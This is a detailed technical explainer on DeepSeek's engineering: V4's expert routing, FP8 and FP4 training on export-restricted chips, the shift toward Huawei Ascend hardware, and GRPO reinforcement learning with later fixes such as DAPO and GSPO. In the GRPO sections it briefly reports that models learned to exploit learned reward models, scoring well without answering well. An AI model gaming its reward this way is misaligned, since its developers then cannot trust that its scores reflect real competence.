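The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3 and about a third more active ones, so each token uses 3 per cent of the parameters, down from 5.5 per cent in V3. DeepSeek kept the small routed experts, the shared experts, and the biases and weak within-text penalty that balance load across experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the changes as minor.

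V4 changes the affinity function, which turns the comparison z = x · e(i) into a score. In V3, DeepSeek had replaced softmax with a sigmoid so that each expert's score no longer depended on the others'. A sigmoid levels off at 1, while V4's function, √(ln(1 + e^z)), keeps growing as the match gets stronger. DeepSeek also removed V3's limit on how many servers one token may visit, which had held down traffic between chips.

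The first few layers changed more. V3 used ordinary dense networks there, and in 2024 Dai and colleagues had found that the load across experts was especially slow to even out in the first layer. V4 uses experts in these layers too, but picks them by applying a fixed formula to the token's identity number, a method called hash routing. The same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the context, so there is no router to train or balance. In the 2-billion-parameter comparison, a model with hash routing throughout had the highest loss of the mixture-of-experts designs, 1.932, though V4 uses it only in the layers where V3 had dense networks.

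### Whether the experts specialise

Dai and colleagues attribute their gains to specialisation, meaning that each expert learns focused knowledge that the others do not duplicate. The measured savings do not depend on this explanation being right. Their main evidence for it is that blocking each token's highest-scoring experts raised the loss more in their model than in the enlarged GShard model, although the two had the same loss beforehand. Their model's experts were evidently harder to replace, which supports the claim about duplication, but the test did not measure what any expert had learned.

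Shared experts may work against specialisation. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 13 open models, five of them from DeepSeek, and identified the experts that contributed most often to correct predictions. In the models with shared experts, the ten most frequent contributors on MMLU were all shared. They suspect that this concentration gives up some of the diversity that many separate experts could offer. Some concentration is expected, however, because shared experts run for every token and were designed to gather common knowledge in one place.

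*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives that purpose some theoretical support. It shows that shared experts can capture the structure common to all inputs, which leaves the routed experts a simpler problem, though the analysis ignores the difficulty of training the router and experts together. The theory explains less about the benefit of splitting experts into smaller ones. For very simple experts, each with a constant output, the error bound depends on the total number of experts divided by the number active. That ratio is eight for both 2 of 16 experts and 8 of 64, so this result cannot explain the improvement that DeepSeek measured.

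*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., November 2026) is the closest test of whether experts specialise by subject. Some earlier studies had found experts that favoured particular subjects, while others had found that routing mostly followed the identity of the token. Zhou and colleagues examined single neurons within the experts and picked out the 6.25 per cent that contributed most for each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds. Between 13 and 23 per cent of the experts held most of the neurons that belonged to one subject alone, and the router sent those experts a larger share of that subject's tokens. The same experts also served other subjects, so knowledge was divided less strictly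 than Dai and colleagues had aimed for. The study tested six models from Alibaba, Z.ai and the OLMoE project, but none from DeepSeek.

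## FP8 training and engineering around restricted chips

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic but makes chips exchange more data, and the H800 had less than half the H100's interconnect bandwidth. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. To get more out of them, its engineers moved most of the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and reorganised training so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. The reorganisation was partly a response to the bandwidth cut caused by the US export rule. An H800 calculated as fast as an H100, so the switch to 8-bit numbers did not make up for that cut, but it let DeepSeek do more training with a limited number of chips.

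### Numbers in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A chip stores a fractional number as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that supplies the detail. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek chose, E4M3, has four bits for the exponent *e* and three for the fraction *m*:

value = ± 2^(e − 7) × (1 + m/8)

E4M3 has three fraction bits, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to 2: 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on to 1.875. BF16, the 16-bit format that most labs use for training, has 128 in the same range. 0.3 rounds to 0.3125 in E4M3, an error of 4 per cent, and to 0.3008 in BF16, an error of 0.3 per cent.

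| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Values from 1 up to 2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 8,388,608 | about 3 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 128 | about 3 × 10^38 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 448 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

An FP8 number takes half the memory and half the network traffic of a BF16 number. FP8 also doubles the H800's peak speed, to about 1,979 trillion operations per second.

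### Why simple FP8 training drifts

A matrix multiplication can tolerate rounding errors of 4 per cent because it adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel. Outliers do more lasting damage. The largest value E4M3 can represent is 448, so the software must first scale each matrix to make its largest entry fit. If one entry is enormous, the scaling pushes all the others towards zero. Entries more than about 29,000 times smaller than the largest lose some of their three fraction bits, and entries more than about 460,000 times smaller become zero.

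The chip itself adds another error, because an H800's arithmetic units keep only 13 fraction bits of the running total when they sum FP8 products. Once the total passes 8,192, they cannot record steps smaller than 1, so small products are lost. DeepSeek tested this on random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum and found errors of up to nearly 2 per cent, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. All of Nvidia's Hopper chips have this limit, so it also affected labs with H100s.

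These errors also build up during training. The backward pass computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer above, so an error near the top spreads to every layer below.

### DeepSeek-V3's remedies

DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scaling factors. Activations, the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, are grouped into tiles of 128 numbers from a single token. Each token in V3 has 56 tiles, and an outlier reduces precision only for the other 127 numbers in its tile. Weights are grouped into blocks of 128 by 128. The software recalculates every group's largest value each time, whereas earlier frameworks estimated it from previous steps.

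The smaller groups also let DeepSeek use the E4M3 format throughout. Earlier FP8 schemes used E4M3 in the forward pass but switched to E5M2 in the backward pass, giving up a fraction bit to cover a wider range of magnitudes. Values within a group of 128 span a narrower range, so DeepSeek could keep the more precise format in both passes.

To keep the sums accurate, DeepSeek's code lets the fast units add up 128 products, then copies the partial total into an FP32 register on the chip's general-purpose cores and starts again. It applies the scaling factors during the copy. One group of threads does the copying while another keeps the fast units running. Nvidia's CUTLASS library had already used this method to move partial sums to higher precision.

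The large matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes, which make up most of the computation, use FP8. DeepSeek kept higher precision for the token embeddings, the final output layer, the router, the normalisation steps and the attention comparisons. It also stored the master copy of the weights and the gradients (the adjustments that training computes) in FP32, and the optimiser's running statistics in BF16. Otherwise, rounding would erase the tiny updates.

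The backward pass reads stored matrices transposed, so a tile that lay along a row now lies along a column, and the software has to rescale it. Square blocks would have avoided this, but when DeepSeek tried them for activation gradients while training a model of about 16 billion parameters on around 300 billion tokens, the training diverged. Its engineers suspect that gradients vary too much from token to token for a block covering 128 tokens to accommodate them.

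DeepSeek also developed an 8-bit format that stores the logarithm of each number. Zhao and colleagues report that it gave better training accuracy than either FP8 format in tests on dense models of about 7 billion parameters. But the H800 has no hardware for the conversion, which added an overhead of 50 to 100 per cent to communication, so V3 does not use the format.

### Earlier work and what DeepSeek added

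FP8 training was several years old by then. IBM researchers had combined two 8-bit formats in 2019, and Nvidia built FP8 units into its Hopper chips and supported them in its Transformer Engine software. In 2023 Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft published *FP8-LM*, which extended low precision from the matrix multiplications to the gradients and the optimiser. According to the 2025 survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*, their scheme cut training memory per parameter from 16 bytes to 6. It also let all the chips share one scaling factor for each matrix, so they could add their gradients directly.

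DeepSeek was more cautious about storage than FP8-LM, using twice as many bytes per parameter. The 12 bytes were divided as follows: four for the master weight, four for the gradient and two for each of the optimiser's two statistics. DeepSeek's advance was finer scaling. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), an independent study of training stability, found no earlier scheme that scaled more finely than one matrix row at a time, and none that used E4M3 in the backward pass.

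Inflection AI, an American start-up, announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model in FP8 on 5,000 H100s, so the survey overstates when it calls V3 the first successful use of FP8 training at industrial scale. The largest labs also rarely disclose their number formats. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no open large model had used FP8 for training before V3. This matters for any argument that scarcity led to FP8 training, because Inflection had access to H100s and sought the same saving a year earlier. DeepSeek contributed a recipe that others could copy, with working code.

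### The check against 16-bit training

DeepSeek trained two pairs of mixture-of-experts models, with one model in each pair in FP8 and the other in BF16. The smaller models each had about 16 billion total parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger models each had about 230 billion and trained on around 0.9 trillion. In both pairs, the FP8 model's loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 model's.

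The 0.25 per cent difference in loss is small. In the expert-design experiments, DeepSeek's layout beat the older GShard layout by about 3 per cent, more than ten times as much. DeepSeek says the 0.25 per cent is within the normal randomness of training, but it published no repeated runs that would let readers measure that randomness. It also reported no comparison at V3's full 671 billion parameters. *To FP8 and Back Again* argues that new FP8 methods need stricter tests of whether they match BF16, because they may suit only the architectures and settings their designers tuned them on.

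FP8 reduced quality very little, but how much time it saved is less clear. It doubles speed in theory, and DeepSeek did not report a measured speedup for the whole run. Dividing V3's roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by its 2,788,000 GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, a third of the H800's BF16 peak and a sixth of its FP8 peak. Much of the remaining capacity went unused for reasons that faster arithmetic could not fix, including time spent moving data.

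### Training over slower links

Nvidia's NVLink interconnect joins the eight H800 chips in a server at 400 GB/s per chip, counting both directions. Each chip can therefore send 200 GB/s, though Zhao and colleagues could achieve only about 160. Each chip also has its own InfiniBand network card, which carries 50 GB/s between servers.

The slower NVLink ruled out tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each matrix multiplication over several chips, which then exchange partial results inside every layer. To let each chip do its multiplications alone during training, DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

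DeepSeek still had to place experts on different chips, so it spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. A token's hidden state has to go to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results have to come back. The engineers found that this communication took about as long as the computation, so a chip that did one after the other would compute only about half the time.

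DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps communication between chips with computation. It divides the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages and feeds small batches of text in from both ends at once. Each chip therefore always has a forward pass and a backward pass to work on, and it sends data for one while calculating for the other.

Feeding batches from both ends also shortens the idle time at the start and finish of each training step, when some stages have nothing to do. If a forward pass through a stage takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, half of it spent computing gradients for the weights, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 idle units for an older standard schedule, 15 for the "zero bubble" schedule that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023, and 14 for DualPipe, ignoring communication. Since the zero bubble schedule had already removed most of the idle time, DualPipe's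 main advantage is that it overlaps communication with computation, but it requires the chips to hold two copies of the model's parameters.

If a token needs several experts on the same server, the network carries its data there only once, and the chips pass it on over the faster NVLink. The traffic between servers therefore depends on how many servers a token visits. DeepSeek made the router choose the four servers whose two best experts had the highest combined score for the token, then pick the eight best experts within those four. If experts were chosen at random, a token would reach about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so the limit cuts traffic by roughly a quarter and halves the worst case.

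This routing rule sometimes keeps a token from an expert that would have suited it better. Zhao and colleagues list the rule among the techniques they tested for effects on accuracy, but the only loss they quantify there is from FP8. DeepSeek had used a similar limit in V2 and dropped it in V4, which suggests that its engineers saw it as a concession to the hardware.

DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent, for moving data. It wrote the code for them partly in PTX, a low-level instruction language beneath CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming platform. Some threads send data over InfiniBand, some forward it from InfiniBand to NVLink, and others receive it. Using PTX gave DeepSeek finer control over how those units used the chip's shared memory, but it tied the code more closely to Nvidia, because PTX is Nvidia's own language. The reserved units were also unavailable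 for calculation, and DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for moving data.

It is hard to tell how much of this the export rule caused. The rule slowed NVLink but not InfiniBand, and an ordinary H100 server has the same eight 50 GB/s network cards. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, nine times the speed of a network card, compared with four times on the H800. Sending a token's data to a server once and forwarding it internally would therefore work even better on H100s. Avoiding tensor parallelism is a clearer response to the slower NVLink.

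Zhao and colleagues built the network as eight separate planes, one for each chip in a server. This let two layers of switches connect up to 16,384 chips at a network cost of about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer design. They deployed just over 2,000 chips "due to policy and regulatory constraints", but did not say which policies they meant.

Slow links hurt in serving as well. Zhao and colleagues calculate a ceiling for V3 in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each exchange in a layer sends one byte per number out and two bytes back:

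(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Overlapping two half-batches doubles this time, and over 61 layers it comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second for each user. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200 racks, which connect 72 chips with links that carry 900 GB/s in each direction. Both figures are theoretical, and they differ only because of network speed.

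### FP4 weights and the fused kernel in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek continued both lines of work in V4. At one byte per parameter, the larger V4 model would fill 20 H800s. DeepSeek stored the expert weights in FP4 to halve that, and used post-training to adapt the model to the lower precision. In each forward pass, the software rounds the FP32 master weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. The backward pass ignores the rounding and passes the gradients directly to the master weights.

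Converting the FP4 weights back to FP8 loses no information, because each 128-by-128 FP8 block has enough exponent range to absorb the separate scaling factors of the 32-number FP4 tiles inside it. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training code unchanged. When the model generates answers in reinforcement learning, it uses the FP4 weights directly, as it will when serving users.

Storing expert weights in FP4 saves memory, but current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this multiplication a third more efficiently. In describing the method, DeepSeek reports no matched run in higher precision like the one for V3. Compute scarcity is also a poor explanation for this step, since OpenAI had released open-weight models with expert weights in the same FP4 format in August 2025.

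DeepSeek wrote a single program, or kernel, to handle both communication and computation for the whole expert layer. The layer has to send out tokens, do two rounds of matrix multiplication and return the results. Older code ran these as separate steps or overlapped them in pairs. DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into small waves. The chip starts computing as soon as one wave's tokens arrive, while it receives the next wave's tokens and sends out the previous wave's results. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, on general inference workloads this ran 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong code that doesn't fuse the steps. It ran up to 1.96 times faster when quick responses matter most, such as in generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips but released only the CUDA version. The speedups are for running a model and are only weak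 evidence about pre-training.

The overlap hides all the traffic only if the chip's links are fast enough for its arithmetic. DeepSeek derived the condition. Let *C* be the chip's computing speed, *B* its interconnect bandwidth, *h* the length of the hidden state and *d* the inner width of an expert. An expert multiplies a token by three matrices of size *h* by *d*, at two operations per entry, which makes 6hd operations. The token travels out at one byte per number and back at two, which makes 3h bytes. Communication stays hidden when

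C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

In the larger V4 model *d* is 3,072, so the bound is 6,144 FLOP per byte. One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Extra bandwidth beyond that brings little benefit, and DeepSeek urged chip makers to aim for this balance instead of always adding bandwidth.

By the same bound, an H800 or H100 running at its FP8 peak would need about 320 GB/s in each direction. The H100's NVLink supplies 450 GB/s, while the H800's, reduced to comply with the 2022 rule, supplies 200. In practice, chips run well below their peak and need less bandwidth. The 50 GB/s available between servers is too little for either chip.

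### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's work on its own kernels also made it easier to move to other chips. Tom's Hardware reported that when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in 2025, Huawei's engineers and an open-source community quickly published instructions and custom code for running the model on Ascend chips. For V4, DeepSeek wrote most of its fused kernels in TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA.

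*The Co-Design*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, draws on a Chinese analysis to argue that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's new Ascend 950 rather than merely adapting it to the chip. DeepSeek says only that it validated the expert kernel on Ascend, and does not claim to have trained V4 there. The bound of 6,144 FLOP per byte applies to any chip, and Nvidia's rack systems also satisfy it.

The software also takes time to mature. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4's serving speed on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei systems and reported a hundredfold improvement within 26 days. Chip comparisons made in the first days after a model's release therefore mean little.

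Training is harder than serving because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, which said the cluster had adjusted all of the model's parameters. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chip makers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training.

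Post-training a model takes far less compute than pre-training it. DeepSeek pre-trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. If each 910C sustained a third of its peak speed, the same share of BF16 peak that V3's chips sustained, 1,000 of them would need about 14 months for that run. Even if the claim is accurate, it shows only that Ascend chips can run the training software for a model of this size, not that Huawei has a cluster on which DeepSeek could have pre-trained it.

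In September 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei released software that lets TileLang programs run on Ascend chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) quotes DeepSeek crediting Huawei's "full support". The two companies tuned computation and communication on a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s. TileLang still supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, so the release makes it easier for developers to switch but does not displace CUDA. Expansión reports that Ascend chips have not caught up with Nvidia's.

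The Ascend 950 suits DeepSeek's methods better than the 910C, which calculates in 16-bit floating point and so gains no speed from FP8 training. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) lists FP8 and FP4 support for the new chip, and 144 GB of memory and 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth for the 950DT, the version meant for training. Even if that bandwidth counts both directions, by DeepSeek's bound the links could support about 6,000 trillion operations per second, more than the chip can perform, so they are unlikely to limit it.

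DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources on 3 November and said DeepSeek had so far used Ascend chips mainly for inference. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for the run and gives 2027 as the possible date.

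## GRPO and reinforcement learning without a critic model

The standard method for reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training, trains a second large model, the critic, alongside the main one. In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead compares several answers to the same question. This mainly saves memory.

### What the critic does

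Suppose a model answers a maths question and a program checks the result, giving a reward R of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ_t A(t) · ∇ log π(t)

Here π(t) is the probability the model gave to token *t* of its answer, and ∇ log π(t) is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. A(t), the advantage, measures how much better or worse the answer was than expected. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without the comparison to an expected result, the updates would depend heavily on whether the questions happened to be easy or hard.

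In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, the critic predicts the final reward, V(t), from the question and the answer so far. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is A(t) = R − V(t), where R is the actual reward. If the critic predicts 0.7 halfway through an answer that turns out wrong and gets a reward of 0, the next token's advantage is −0.7.

PPO also updates the model several times on one batch of answers, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. To limit the drift, it tracks how much each token's probability has changed, w(t) = π_new(t) / π_old(t), and maximises

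min[ w(t) · A(t), clip(w(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A(t) ]

The clip function keeps w(t) between the two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability no longer increases the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before.

A critic is usually about as large as the model it judges. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is also hard to train, because the reward normally arrives only at the last token while the critic must make a prediction at every token.

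### The group as the yardstick

For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers, scores them and computes one advantage for every answer:

A(i) = [ r(i) − mean(r) ] / std(r)

Here r(i) is the reward of answer *i*, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. All tokens in an answer share its advantage. GRPO then maximises

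(1/G) Σ_i (1/length(i)) Σ_t { min[ w(i,t) · A(i), clip(w(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A(i) ] − β · KL }

The KL term penalises the model for moving away from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling had already proposed using other answers to the same question as a baseline. In the same month as DeepSeek's paper, Ahmadian and colleagues published RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor of G / (G − 1), where G is the number of answers sampled per question.

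### What it saves and what it costs

A critic the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 100 H800s, at the 12 bytes per parameter that V3 used in training. Leaving out the critic also reduces computation. By the usual rule of thumb, each token takes two operations per active parameter to generate, two to run through the reference model and six for the update. A critic would add at least six to those ten, so GRPO cuts computation by more than a third. It cuts training time by less, because the answers have to be generated with or without a critic, and memory speed limits that step.

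Without a critic, GRPO needs several answers to every question. A group of 8 gives only a rough estimate of how hard a question is. If the model's true success rate is one half, the group mean is typically off by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a group of 64. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found higher accuracy and steadier advantages with groups of 8 than with groups of 2. A lab can get larger groups by generating more text or by covering fewer questions. In each training step of R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek used 512 answers to only 32 questions.

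### From DeepSeekMath to R1

Shao and colleagues first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 answers to each and scored them with a separate reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GPT-4 scored 52.9 per cent on MATH at the time. Accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not used in this stage of training, rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent.

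These gains show that reinforcement learning with GRPO helped, but not that it matched PPO, because Shao and colleagues did not train a model with PPO. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they compared GRPO with simpler methods, such as training only on the model's own right answers, and GRPO did better. After GRPO training, a majority vote over many of the 7B model's answers was more accurate, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not rise. The training had therefore made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

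For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base version of V3, without first training it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fixed rules that rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because, in large runs, the model learned to score well without answering well. Using rules instead removed another large model from the process, leaving only the trained model and its reference copy.

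The run took 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or to 86.7 per cent when taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Those scores were striking in January 2025 but are now ordinary. Part of the rise came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.

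R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then used GRPO, then trained on filtered answers, and finally ran GRPO again for 1,700 steps. It used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of those steps, because longer exposure led the model to exploit them.

### Whether PPO does worse

For the R1 paper, DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a mixture-of-experts model of 16 billion parameters. PPO did far worse than GRPO at its default setting of λ = 0.95, but came close at λ = 1. PPO calculates each token's advantage from later changes in the critic's prediction, weighting a change *n* tokens ahead by λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.6 per cent, so the advantages of early tokens in a long answer depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions and barely on the actual result.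 At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, R − V(t), so the critic supplies only a baseline.

Other teams' results are mixed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes two projects that did well with PPO at λ = 1. One of them, Logic-RL, found PPO significantly better than GRPO. *Search-R1* (2025), which covers models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained to use a search engine, reports that GRPO learned faster because a critic needs time to warm up, but GRPO's rewards later collapsed while PPO stayed stable. Final performance was similar. *R-Search* (2025), on a similar task with models of the same sizes, found GRPO generally better, especially with the larger model. Since a well-tuned PPO can give comparable results, GRPO's clear advantages are that it uses fewer computing resources and has no critic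 to tune.

### Long wrong answers and lopsided groups

GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore pushes each of its tokens down by 0.00058 if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. The model can soften the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more, while for right answers it has an incentive to write less.

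Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to correct it. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the standard deviation. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers trained with GRPO kept getting longer after the rewards had levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traced much of the lengthening to training on wrong answers.

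This bias matters for efficiency because every extra token takes compute, both in training and in use. DeepSeek took the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may have caused some of the growth. The R1 paper does not settle the question, because its formula treats whole answers and does not divide by length, while its comments on clipping refer to tokens. Liu and colleagues also found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, so the bias is not unique to GRPO.

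Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If 1 of 8 answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each right answer when half are right. When the absolute values of all eight advantages are added up, the 1-in-8 question has 66 per cent of the half-right question's weight, up from 44 per cent without the division. Liu and colleagues call this a bias towards very easy and very hard questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says such questions have larger advantages than half-right ones, which is true of the rare answer but not of the group as a whole.

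Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 GPU-hours. It scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, up from 16.7 per cent for the base model with the same prompt format. Such a small run worked partly because the base model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, was already good at maths.

### ByteDance's repairs

DeepSeek did not publish its training code for R1, and a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University first got much worse results when it tried GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Its model scored 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. In *DAPO* (2025) the team describes its repairs, which it added one at a time:

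| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + average over all tokens, not within each answer | 42 |
| + discard groups with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The clipping change addresses a problem in which the model's answers to a question became nearly identical. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. Unlikely choices that work therefore become more common only slowly. DeepSeek had raised the limit much further for R1, setting ε to 10. Its engineers found that a low limit cut off the updates for many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

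The last repair deals with groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a question 95 per cent of the time will get all 16 answers right in 44 per cent of groups. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

DAPO beat DeepSeek's score with half the training steps, but each step used more generated text than the batch size suggests, which makes the team's main efficiency claim hard to interpret. The team points out that the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes, so the extra sampling need not slow a step much. The table also shows the repairs added in only one order, and the gain measured for each might differ in another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the eight-point gain from the last repair equals between two and three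 problems, although the team averaged 32 attempts at each.

### Mixture-of-experts models and GSPO

In a mixture-of-experts model, an update can change which experts process a token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba measured this on the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). After one update, about 10 per cent of the experts active for the same answer had changed. The token ratios w(i,t) then fluctuated sharply, and training with GRPO failed to converge. Alibaba had been recording the experts each token used and forcing the updated model to use them again, which took extra memory and communication.

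Zheng and colleagues see a deeper fault in the ratios. A ratio of this kind corrects for the difference between the old and new models only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one sampled token at each position. The resulting noise builds up over long answers, and they report collapses from which no change of settings could recover a model. Their method, GSPO, gives each whole answer a single ratio:

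s(i) = [ π_new(answer i) / π_old(answer i) ]^(1/length(i))

The ratio s(i) is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips the whole answer when s(i) falls below 0.9997 or rises above 1.0004. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, doubling the probability of one token raises s(i) to 1.0007, enough to exclude a correct answer from the update. GSPO therefore clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

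In Alibaba's test, GSPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on mathematics and programming with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues had tuned GRPO's clipping limits and let it use the recorded experts, which GSPO did not need, but they compared the methods on only one model. Alibaba then used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. DeepSeek had trained the much larger R1 with GRPO, so the collapse is not inevitable in mixture-of-experts models.

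GSPO may work for a different reason than the one Zheng and colleagues give. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary test on the same model that kept the clipping of whole answers but removed s(i) as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, which is plausible because s(i) is so close to 1 that it barely changes what it multiplies. This suggests that the gain comes from leaving out answers whose probability under the model has already changed too much.

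GSPO's own weakness is that it applies the same correction to every token in an answer. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that this makes it harder to tell which tokens deserve credit and that the tight limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) makes a similar objection and applies the correction to segments of an answer instead. GSPO has nonetheless spread beyond Alibaba. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn a series of tasks, uses it for every stage of training.

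### Specialists and a merger in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, but no longer to train the final model directly. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. DeepSeek first trained each specialist on high-quality examples from its field, then applied GRPO with reward models suited to that field.

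DeepSeek then merged the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher has written. Here the student writes the text itself, and the teachers, which are DeepSeek's own specialists and not a rival's models, supply the probabilities they would have given each possible next token. At each position, training minimises the reverse KL divergence:

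Σ_x S(x) · log[ S(x) / T(x) ]

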